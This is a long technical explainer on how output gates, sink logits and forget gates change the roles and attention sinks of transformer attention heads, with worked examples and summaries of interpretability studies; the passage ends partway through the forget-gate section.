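# How gated and differential attention change what attention heads do

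## How standard attention heads work and how their roles are measured

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in the sequence. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, then retrieves a weighted mixture of the information stored there. In the standard design, a function called softmax produces the weights.

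Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have worked out what many individual softmax heads do. Some attend to the previous token, some find and copy earlier text, and many put most of their attention on the first token for no obvious reason. Newer models change the attention layer itself. Some multiply a head's output by a learned gate, and others use forget gates that reduce the weight of older positions. Gated linear attention drops softmax and keeps a fixed-size memory, while differential attention subtracts one softmax map from another. Whether heads still play the familiar roles after these changes depends on which parts of the standard head those roles require.

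### From queries, keys and values to a written output

Every position in a transformer carries a vector, the residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added to it. A head reads from this stream at some positions and adds to it at others. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i. The head multiplies xᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i. The dot product of the two, divided by the square root of the number of entries d in a key, is the attention logit:

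sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Softmax exponentiates the logits for position i and divides each by their total:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The head's attention map is the table of these weights, with one row for each reading position. The head uses row i to compute a weighted sum of the values, rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. A fourth learned matrix, W_O, converts rᵢ into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at position i. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, the scores the model uses to predict the next token.

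In these formulas W_Q and W_K matter only through their product W_QᵀW_K, and W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this fact to split a head into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head reads, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it writes from there. If a researcher records the attention map and holds it fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of its inputs, and the OV circuit can be studied alone. One complication is that the softmax denominator makes the weight on each token depend on the logits of all the others.

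Suppose an attention head processes the five-token sequence BOS, A, B, C, A, where BOS is a beginning-of-sequence marker. The query comes from the second A, and the head's logits are 2 for BOS, 3 for B and 0 for the other tokens.

| | BOS | A | B | C | A (query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 1 | 20.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

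The exponentials sum to about 30.5, and dividing each one by that sum gives the weights in the bottom row. A logit of 0 still gets a weight of 0.03, and BOS receives nearly a quarter of the attention although it carries no information about A, B or C.

### Previous-token, induction and retrieval heads

The logits in the example are those of an induction head, which completes "A B … A" with "B". It is not obvious how the head finds B, because the query comes from the second A and nothing in B's own embedding connects it with A.

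Elhage and colleagues traced the answer to two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. At the position of B, it copies the preceding A into the residual stream. The induction head's key matrix in the later layer reads that copy, so the key at B encodes that A came before it. This key matches the query at the second A, which encodes A, so B gets a high attention logit. The first A does not, even though it is the same token as the query, because its key encodes the BOS before it. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the attended token, raising the next-token logit of B. They call this K-composition because one head's output feeds another head's keys. It needs at least two layers, and in their experiments induction heads never appeared in one-layer models.

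The mechanism is visible in trained weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers of one head each to recall labels from a list of item-label pairs. In the first layer, the position-to-position scores had one dominant diagonal, which linked each position to the one before it. The second layer matched the query against what the first had retrieved, and the output layer produced the token found there. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training changes the weights along only 19 dimensions, under assumptions such as weights that start at zero. Three of these dimensions grew large, corresponding to the previous-position link, the match and the copy. Training only those three gave almost the same learning curve.

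Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of one in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. "Induction head" therefore names a behaviour that need not depend on a previous-token head.

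Retrieval heads copy requested information from a distant place in a long context. Wu and colleagues introduced them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), using the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides a short answer, the needle, at a random place in a long irrelevant text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. The same retrieval heads appeared in a base model and in versions trained further for chat or longer contexts, so the role seems to form early and persist.

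### Scoring a head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the next-token logit of the token it attends to (copying). They test both properties on random tokens so that memorised phrases cannot affect the results.

The clearest formula for prefix matching comes from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, who call it the induction score. They draw 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀, append the same 50 again as r′₁ … r′₅₀, and add up the attention that each token in the second copy gives to the successor of its twin in the first:

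S = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 50

Dividing by the total attention puts the score between 0 and 1, and the score is then averaged over 1,000 random sequences. Each softmax row sums to 1, so the total here is 50. In the five-position example, the corresponding quantity for the final A is its weight on B, 0.66. Olsson and colleagues run a similar test with 25 random tokens repeated four times. For previous-token heads, they use ordinary text and average the weight from each position to the one before it.

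The copying score measures a head's OV circuit. Olsson and colleagues take the head's output on 25 random tokens, pass it directly through the unembedding matrix and discard every next-token logit that the head does not raise above the average. They then compute the attended token's share of the remaining increase across all tokens in the sample, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tested for copying using only the weights. They multiplied out the whole path from token embedding through the OV circuit to next-token logits and looked for positive eigenvalues, which roughly mean that groups of tokens raise their own probability. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some attended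 tokens.

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends but not what it writes, so a head can score high on prefix matching and low on copying. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On ordinary text, it helped with translation by attending to the corresponding word in another language, and they suspect that later layers complete the translation.

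The retrieval score is cruder because it considers only the token to which a head gives the most attention at each step. The head counts as retrieving that token if the token lies inside the needle and is the one the model generates. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the score as the overlap between the tokens a head retrieves this way and the needle. If the BOS logit in the example rose from 2 to 3.5, BOS would take 0.59 of the attention and B would keep 0.36. The head would then score zero for retrieving B, even if BOS contributed nothing to its output and B supplied nearly all of it.

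A fixed list of retrieval heads, chosen by average score, hides how much the set of active heads changes from token to token. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the retrieval criterion separately to every generated token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, about 13 heads met the criterion at a typical step, but 238 met it at least once. The heads active at one step overlapped only modestly with those active at the next. Switching off the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than switching off the same number of heads with the highest average scores.

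### How strong the evidence for induction heads is

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the prediction loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Induction heads formed during the same short period. Both changes might have a common cause, such as the network learning at that moment to combine layers in general.

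Two interventions strengthen the case. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key became a learned blend of the current position's key and the previous position's. This gives the network what a previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. So the circuit needs the previous token's identity in the key, but how it gets there seems to matter little. In the other intervention, they removed heads one at a time while holding the attention maps fixed. In small models without feed-forward layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. They didn't remove heads from the large models, so their evidence there is mostly correlational.

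In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how much of a head's effect its label captures. In two-layer attention-only models, he replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact "A B … A" matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. In these models, "previous-token head" is therefore a nearly complete description, but "induction head" leaves about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and its idealised version also needed the first token as a place to attend.

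More recent work supports the induction circuit, but the claim that it accounts for most in-context learning in large models looks doubtful if in-context learning means picking up a task from examples. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, built a synthetic task in which a model must find the one earlier vector correlated with the query and copy its successor. Whenever a transformer solved the task, its previous-token and induction scores rose sharply together as the loss fell, in models of 2 to 32 layers. Yin and Steinhardt, though, studied 12 language models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that learning a task from a few examples in the prompt depends mainly on another group, function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models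 above a billion parameters fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Induction heads still mattered for the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, at least in the larger models.

### Why a softmax head cannot stay silent

An induction head has nothing useful to add when the current token has not occurred before, but it still outputs a weighted average of value vectors. Softmax can't set all the weights to zero, because exponentials are always positive and the weights must sum to 1.

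In *Differential Transformer V2*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the mixture can be. Size here is the root mean square of a vector's entries, and the values at n positions are assumed to be uncorrelated and all of size 1. The cross terms then vanish, so the squared size of the mixture is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is smallest when all the weights equal 1/n and approaches 1 as a single position's weight approaches 1. The size of the mixture therefore lies between 1/√n and 1, whatever the logits. In the five-position example, the minimum is 0.45 and the actual size is 0.70.

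The floor is low at long range, about 0.01 for 8,192 positions. But a head can reach it only by weighting every position equally, which switches off the matching that makes the head useful. Real values are also probably somewhat correlated, and averaging does not remove what they have in common. The output matrix W_O cannot mute the head at some positions and not others, because it applies the same transformation at every position.

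A head's output can fall below the minimum if its values differ in size. Suppose the match in the example disappears, so that B's logit falls to 0 while BOS's stays at 2. BOS then takes 0.65 of the attention and the other four positions get 0.09 each. If every value has size 1, the head still writes a vector of size 0.67. If BOS has a value of size 0.1 instead, the output shrinks to 0.19, well below the minimum. Elhage and colleagues observed this in their small models, where an induction head that finds no match attends to the first token, and the value vectors at such resting positions are small.

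The resting-place account is one explanation of attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention though they carry little relevant information. Lin and colleagues, who credit Xiao and colleagues with discovering sinks in 2023, offer another, connecting sinks with numerical stability. The two accounts are compatible. The resting-place account has some support from engineering, since Ye and colleagues report that letting the output size fall to zero helps eliminate sinks. This is part of the appeal of gates and subtraction.

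Massive activations often occur at the same tokens as attention sinks and are easy to confuse with them. A massive activation is a value in the hidden state (the vector passed between layers at each position) that is far larger than the rest, while a sink appears in the attention map. A change to the attention layer could therefore remove one and leave the other.

Sinks also make raw attention maps misleading. Elhage and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the size of the value it applies to. The product is the simplest form of an effective weight, which measures how much a position contributes to what the head writes. If the BOS value has size 0.1, the BOS weight of 0.24 in the original example becomes an effective weight of 0.02, lower than those of the unmatched tokens, while B stays at 0.66.

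### Four meanings of "sparse"

Claims that one form of attention is "sparser" than another are hard to compare because "sparse" can refer to several measurements. One of these, map sparsity, is the share of attention weights close to zero, which depends on the threshold used. In the example, three of the five weights count as near zero at a threshold of 0.05, but none do at 0.01.

Low entropy is different from sparsity. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, from 0 when one position gets all of it to log n when all n positions get the same amount. The example has an entropy of 0.95 nats, out of a maximum of 1.61. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens gives each about 0.0001, so its map counts as almost entirely sparse under nearly any threshold, even though its entropy is as high as possible.

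Gate sparsity is the share of gate values close to zero, so it does not apply to a plain softmax head, which has no gates. In a gated model, it does not measure how concentrated the attention maps are. A gate near zero can suppress the output of a head whose map is spread over the whole context, and an open gate can pass on the output of a head with a very concentrated map.

Last, a head's output can be close to zero. If BOS has a logit of 6 in the example and every other token has 0, BOS takes 99% of the attention and the entropy falls below 0.1 nats. The head then writes a vector of size close to 1 if the BOS value has size 1, but almost nothing if it has size 0.1, even though the attention map is identical.

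## Output gates: letting a head write nothing

An output gate is a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies what a head has read before the output matrix W_O adds it to the residual stream. This gives the head a more direct way to write nothing than attending to a token with a small value vector.

Take one head at position i, with rᵢ as its weighted sum of values and xᵢ as the hidden state that enters the layer. The gate then works in two steps:

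gᵢ = σ(W_G xᵢ)

r′ᵢ = gᵢ ⊙ rᵢ

W_G is an extra learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write the same operation for all positions at once as Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW).

The gate depends on the hidden state xᵢ at the current position, not on the attention weights or what the head has just retrieved. An induction head's gate therefore cannot respond directly to whether the head has found a match. It can only use the information about the context that earlier layers have written into xᵢ.

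When nothing matches in the five-token example, the plain head puts 65% of its attention on BOS, whose logit is 2, and writes a vector of size 0.67, or 0.19 if BOS has a small value vector. A head with a gate of 0.12, close to the average that Qiu and colleagues measured, doesn't have to concentrate its attention on BOS, so all its logits can be 0. Each token then gets 20% of the attention, which gives the attention map the highest possible entropy. The weighted sum has size 0.45, but the gate reduces it to 0.05, so the head writes almost nothing.

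The gate might also help when there is a match. In the plain head, BOS keeps its logit of 2 even then, so B gets 66% of the attention. If that logit can drop to 0, B gets 83%. This gain follows from the arithmetic but would still need checking on real induction heads.

### An early gate, built to prevent outliers

An early test of this idea came from work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits. Quantization works poorly when a few values are very large, because a small number of steps must then cover a wide range. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) looked for the source of these outliers in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. More than 97% of the outliers they recorded in two late layers occurred at separator tokens, full stops and commas. The attention head linked to the worst-affected dimension often put almost all its attention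 on these same tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the head barely changed the residual stream.

Bondarenko and colleagues propose an explanation for why some feed-forward layers write very large values. To write almost nothing, a head must give all informative tokens weights close to zero, and softmax does this only if the logits are far apart. Normalisation rescales the hidden state before it reaches the attention layer, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to write very large values to keep the logits far apart. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so training keeps increasing those values.

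If this is right, a head that can output nothing by other means should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues gave every head a gate with one value per position, which added less than 0.009% to BERT's parameters. The largest activation in the attention outputs fell from 735 to 39. Storing the model in 8 bits raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.49 to 1,294 without the gates, but only from 4.45 to 4.65 with them.

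They also tried clipping small softmax weights to exactly zero. In BERT, this worked about as well as the gate, but it made a 125-million-parameter version of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, worse, while the gate improved it. In the largest OPT model they tried, with 1.3 billion parameters, the gate cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 but raised perplexity slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21. Their evidence about attention maps consists of individual examples, which show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

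### Five places to put a gate

Qiu and colleagues, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, compared about 30 variants of gated attention. They tested these mainly on a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, only a few of which process each token. The model has 15 billion parameters, with 2.54 billion active for any one token, and they trained each version on 400 billion tokens. They also trained ordinary dense models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

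A gate can act on the queries, the keys or the values, on the weighted sum that each head computes, or on the layer's final output after W_O. An elementwise gate has a separate value for every entry of the vector it multiplies, while a headwise gate has a single value for the whole head. Each head can have its own gate, or all heads can share one. With elementwise gates, the five positions gave these results in the mixture-of-experts model:

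| Position of the gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| Weighted sum, before W_O | 5.761 |
| Values | 5.820 |
| Queries | 5.981 |
| Keys | 6.016 |
| Final output, after W_O | 6.017 |

Extra parameters do not explain the gain. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but when Qiu and colleagues used the same number to add 16 query heads instead, perplexity only fell to 5.953. A headwise gate in the best position lowered it to 5.792 with 1.6 million extra parameters.

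Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the difference between positions to non-linearity. In a plain head, token j contributes aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ. The head applies the same matrix W_O W_V to every token it reads, and the matrix has rank at most 128 because W_V compresses the hidden state to 128 entries. The limit is tighter in these models because eight query heads share each set of values.

A gate on the weighted sum changes the product to W_O diag(gᵢ) W_V, where diag(gᵢ) is a matrix with the gate values on its diagonal. This product varies with the reading position, so no single fixed matrix can replace it. A gate on the values also sits between W_V and W_O. A gate after W_O leaves the product W_O W_V unchanged. By that point W_O has added the heads' outputs together, so the gate cannot remove one head's output without affecting the others. Gates on queries and keys only change the logits, so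 the softmax weights still sum to 1.

Other ways of adding non-linearity between the matrices also helped. Normalising each head's output separately, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Applying SiLU, a smooth non-linear function, lowered it only to 5.975. But adding a linear function of the current hidden state to the head's output gave 5.882, a larger improvement than SiLU alone, so non-linearity is probably only part of the explanation.

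### What changed in the gated models

The best gate was nearly closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116. Averaged over layers, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation in the hidden state fell from 1,053 to 94. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

The dense models gained less. Qiu and colleagues narrowed the gated models' feed-forward layers to keep the parameter count the same. Gating lowered the 28-layer model's perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 with 400 billion training tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 with 3.5 trillion. The gated models also lost less accuracy than the ungated ones when the researchers extended the context window.

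Training also became more stable. With 48 layers and twice the usual learning rate, the ungated model ended at a perplexity of 9.195 and the gated model at 7.325. In a longer run at that rate, the ungated model diverged. Qiu and colleagues suspect that massive activations cause rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic used for training. But training still failed to converge when they capped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers directly, so large activations are unlikely to be the whole cause.

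Qiu and colleagues use "sparse" to describe the gate values and the gated head outputs, not the attention maps. Most gate values lie below 0.5, with many close to 0. To check that the gate does more than shrink all outputs equally, they multiplied the ungated head outputs by the average gate value, which produced fewer near-zero entries than the real gate did. The effect on the maps is less clear. In layer 21 the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%, while in the last layer attention became more concentrated on individual tokens. A drop in first-token attention therefore doesn't mean that the maps become more or less sparse overall.

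In the gated model, the average absolute value of the heads' outputs was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The plain model's outputs were about as small as the gated ones, without any gate. This suggests that the gates replace attention sinks as a way of keeping outputs small, which fits the resting-place account of sinks.

### Which property of the gate removes the sink

Qiu and colleagues varied one property of the gate at a time in the mixture-of-experts model. They report one result for each variant, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences in perplexity may be noise.

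| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.467 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output gate, elementwise | 0.116 | 0.048 | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output gate, headwise | 0.172 | 0.073 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output gate, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 0.301 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Output gate, same for every input | 0.335 | 0.364 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Output gate, held above 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 892 | 5.900 |
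| Value gate, elementwise | 0.221 | 0.297 | 125 | 5.820 |

Keeping the gate above 0.5 preserves the non-linearity but prevents the gate from shutting off the head's output. This variant achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity (0.126 out of 0.265), while the sink hardly changed. So the non-linearity seems to account for some of the improvement, and the sink disappears only if the gate can close. This split is rough because halving the gate's range also weakens the non-linearity.

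The gate must also respond to the input. When the gate's learned values were the same for every token, 36% of attention still went to the first token. A fixed gate scales a head's output the same way at every position, so it cannot silence the head only where it has nothing to write.

Gating only the values weakens the attention sink but leaves most of it in place, and the same is true of shared gates. In Qiu and colleagues' measurements, attention to the first token falls from 0.467 to 0.297 with value gates and to 0.301 with shared gates, a drop of more than a third in both cases. Yet they write that both kinds of gate reduce massive activations without reducing attention to the first token.

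Why a value gate leaves a sink becomes clear from where its input comes from. The gate on position j uses only information from position j, so every later position reads the same gated value:

r′ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ gⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a head should write nothing at position i but use the values of A, B and C at position i + 1. Closing the value gates on A, B and C would lose their values at both positions. Instead, the head can close the gate on BOS and attend to BOS at position i. In the five-token example, a gate of 0.1 on BOS has the same effect as a BOS value of size 0.1. The value gate reduces what the head writes when it attends to BOS, but the head still has to attend to it.

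Wang (2026) observed this directly in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, a single-author preprint on small models. In a model with 124 million parameters and no gates, 6.0% of attention went to the first token, whose value vector was less than half the normal size. In one with a gate computed from each value vector, the first token received 7.1% of attention, but its value vector was normal in size and the gate suppressed it.

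Value gates still improve prediction, which Wang attributes to filtering noise. A hidden state carries many features at once, so a value vector can contain material irrelevant to the head, and a gate can suppress it. To measure the effect of filtering separately, Wang first gave each head another way to write nothing, then added value gates. The gates lowered the loss by a further 0.004 nats at 10 million parameters and 0.009 at 350 million. These are small effects in small models. Wang also did not train the output gate that Qiu and colleagues recommend, so the relative contributions of writing nothing and filtering noise may differ for that gate.

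### A separate test in 7-billion-parameter models

More than one laboratory has found that gates remove sinks. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models in the style of Meta's Llama on 100 billion tokens each. Their baseline had a sink ratio of 46.0%. This is close to the 46.7% reported by Qiu and colleagues only by coincidence, because that figure is average first-token attention, a different measure.

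| Gate in the 7-billion-parameter models | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| One value per channel, from the hidden state | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| One value per head, from the hidden state | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One value per token for all heads, from the hidden state | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| One fixed value per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
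| From the token's position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| From the token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

The gate in the last row is computed from the token's initial embedding, so it varies between tokens but is the same every time a given token occurs. It left a sink ratio of 31.1%. The gate needs to be computed from the hidden state, which also contains context gathered by earlier layers. This makes sense for a head whose work depends on context, because the token A alone doesn't show whether A has occurred before.

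Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found almost no change in perplexity. The two groups used different architectures, data and amounts of training, so the evidence for the gate's effect on sinks is stronger than the evidence that it improves prediction. Sinks can also grow with training. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data for their ungated model, its sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. But Qiu and colleagues report no sinks in gated models even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

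These experiments also show that sinks and massive activations can occur separately, although an output gate reduces both. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, value gates reduced the largest activation to 125, but 30% of attention still went to the first token. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% but the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470.

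The attention weights in a gated head still sum to 1 at every position, but the head's output need no longer reflect where that attention went. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a review of this work, traces sinks to the fixed total of attention that a head must distribute, and concludes that any change that lets a head distribute less will remove them. That is not quite right for gates, because they leave the total unchanged. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) more accurately describes the gate as a way for a head to do nothing without sending attention to an empty token. According to Wang's summary of that paper, some sinks have a different function and broadcast information to other positions, and gates do not address those.

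### How the gate affects training

An output gate is present throughout training, so it may prevent sinks from forming, not just make them unnecessary afterwards. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) examined this in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* by looking at the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights.

Gradients flow backwards along the attention weights. Let δₜ be the gradient that arrives at a head's gated output at position t. The gradient that reaches the value vector at position s is then

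Σₜ aₜₛ (gₜ ⊙ δₜ), for t from s onwards

Without the gate factor, a first token that receives a lot of attention from every later position also accumulates gradient from all of them. Earlier work that Kim and colleagues build on suggests that massive activations develop in response to this gradient pressure. The gate multiplies each term in the gradient by a number below 1, so it reduces the pressure even if the attention map stays the same.

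Kim and colleagues trained two models, one gated and one ungated, with the 410-million-parameter architecture of Pythia, a family of open research models. The gradient at the first token's value was 25 times the average at other positions in the ungated model and 5.7 times in the gated one. Adding the gate reduced average attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013 and the largest activation from 320 to 67. In a gated model with a billion parameters, they held the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recalculated the first token's gradient with and without the gate. The gate made it much smaller in every layer.

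A factor below 1 tends to shrink a gradient almost by mathematical necessity, so the useful information is the size of the reduction. There is less evidence that weaker gradients lead to smaller activations. All three quantities fell together in the gated model, which fits the proposed causal chain but does not show that the changes happened in that order.

They also tested whether the gate acts selectively on the sink. They split the pattern of attention outputs across positions into components and compared those that closely follow the attention to the sink with those that do not. The gate left under 5% of the energy in both groups. The groups differed only after all features were rescaled to the same variance, when the components aligned with the sink kept 74% of their strength and the others kept 94.5%. So the gate mostly shrinks all components, and it shrinks those aligned with the sink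 somewhat more. In both earlier studies, headwise gates, which scale the whole head by one number, removed the sink almost as well as elementwise gates, so removing it does not require selecting among the entries within a head.

### What the gates reveal about head specialisation

One gate shared by all the heads in a layer works less well than separate gates. In the 15-billion-parameter model, sharing the gate raised its average value from 0.116 to 0.271 and left 30% of attention on the first token. The simplest explanation is that heads are useful at different tokens, so a shared gate has to stay partly open whenever any of them is useful. Sun and colleagues' result with one gate value per token supports this explanation.

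This is evidence of coarse specialisation. It indicates that heads differ in when they should write, but doesn't show what they write. Sharing a gate across heads also made prediction only slightly worse. A shared elementwise gate reached a perplexity of 5.801, compared with 5.792 for separate headwise gates, although the sinks in the two models differed by a factor of four.

Qiu and colleagues did not score the heads of their gated models for previous-token attention, prefix matching or retrieval, so we can't compare their roles with those of heads in the plain model. The formula allows heads to become either more or less specialized. A head that can write nothing might specialize in one narrow function, since it no longer adds noise when that function isn't needed. An elementwise gate could equally let a head perform several functions with one attention map, by passing different entries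 of its output at different tokens.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) compares softmax with normalisations that let a head write nothing, though only in a theoretical study of a toy model. The model has a single attention layer and no learned output gate. Each input is a short sequence of random vectors, one of which contains a hidden signal, and the model must return that vector. The signal combines several fixed directions in proportions that vary between sequences. The model's answer is the average of its heads' outputs, so a head that fails to detect the signal adds noise.

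They trained this model with several rules for computing the attention weights. One of them, softmax-1, adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

aₕⱼ = v exp(sₕⱼ) / (exp(bₕ) + Σₖ exp(sₕₖ))

Here h labels the head, bₕ is a learned bias, and v is a learned scale shared by all heads. When all of a head's logits are low, the constant dominates and the weights shrink towards zero. Another rule, Bayes-softmax, replaces each head's own denominator with the average of all heads' denominators, so a head with low logits contributes little when another has high ones.

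Heads that could output nothing performed better. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when a signal and its exact opposite can both occur, the error of plain softmax never reaches zero, however strong the signal. Multiplying each head by a learned but fixed number does not remove this limit, which is consistent with the poor results for input-independent gates in real models. With softmax-1, the error can go to zero as the signal grows.

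But being able to write nothing was not enough to make each head detect a single direction. Although softmax-1 heads focused more sharply on the relevant vector than softmax heads, both learned mixtures of the directions. Bayes-softmax heads tended to learn one each. On images of handwritten digits, each softmax head likewise responded to a blend of digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads responded to distinct ones.

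An output gate is closer to softmax-1 than to Bayes-softmax, because each head's gate works independently of the others. If the toy model's results generalize, output gates should reduce the noise from idle heads without necessarily giving each head a cleaner role. This is a large extrapolation from a one-layer model to a language model, where later layers can respond to what earlier heads have written.

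### Released models that let heads fall silent

Output gates have moved from experiments into released models. Kim and colleagues name Qwen3-Next, which the Qwen team announced in September 2025, as a production-scale model with this gate, but their own measurements come from smaller models. The original results cover a model of 15 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The review of attention sinks mentioned above warns against assuming that these results carry over to current deployments, which it says differ in both architecture and context length.

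OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, lets its heads output close to zero without a separate gate. As Wang describes it, each head has a learned sink logit bₕ, which adds exp(bₕ) to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with that logit and a value of zero.

Despite the different construction, a sink logit is mathematically a headwise output gate. The head's output equals that of an ordinary softmax head multiplied by

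pᵢ = Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) / (exp(bₕ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

Suppose bₕ is 3 in the five-token example. If B has a logit of 3 and every other token has a logit of 0, the factor is 0.55. If nothing matches and all logits are 0, the factor falls to 0.20. This implicit gate responds directly to whether the head has found a match, which the gate of Qiu and colleagues cannot do, and it doesn't need information from the wider context.

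Wang's measurements suggest that trained models make heavy use of the sink logit. In the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, the imaginary token receives between 34% and 48% of attention, and the first real token has a value vector of ordinary size. In Wang's own 350-million-parameter model, the imaginary token receives 53% and the first token receives 0.7%, compared with 11% for the first token in the same model without a sink logit.

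## Forget gates in softmax attention: short-range and long-range heads

A forget gate changes the relative weights a head gives to earlier tokens. It is a learned factor between 0 and 1 at each position that weakens attention to everything before that position, so a head with low gates attends mostly to nearby text. Output gates and sink logits leave those relative weights unchanged because they act on everything a head has read at a position. Recurrent networks have long used forget gates to clear a fixed-size memory. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) built them into softmax attention and named the resulting model FoX.

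### From gates to attention weights

Each head computes one gate value per token from the hidden state xₜ, using a learned vector w_f and a learned number b_f of its own:

fₜ = σ(w_f · xₜ + b_f)

When position i reads position j, the head multiplies together all the gates after j, up to and including the one at i:

Fᵢⱼ = fⱼ₊₁ × fⱼ₊₂ × … × fᵢ

It then multiplies each exponential in the softmax by this product. Multiplying an exponential by F is the same as adding log F to its logit, so with Dᵢⱼ = log Fᵢⱼ the attention weights become

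aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Dᵢₖ)

The bias D is 0 for the current token and either stays level or falls with distance, so the gates can only weaken distant tokens, a limit that Shin (2026) points out in *Forget Attention*. Each gate affects attention from its own position and every later one. A gate of 0.01 at C, for example, divides the attention weights of BOS, A and B relative to C by 100 for all of those positions. An output gate at C would affect only the head's output at C.

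Suppose every gate is 0.5 in the five-token example:

| | BOS | A | B | C | A (query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
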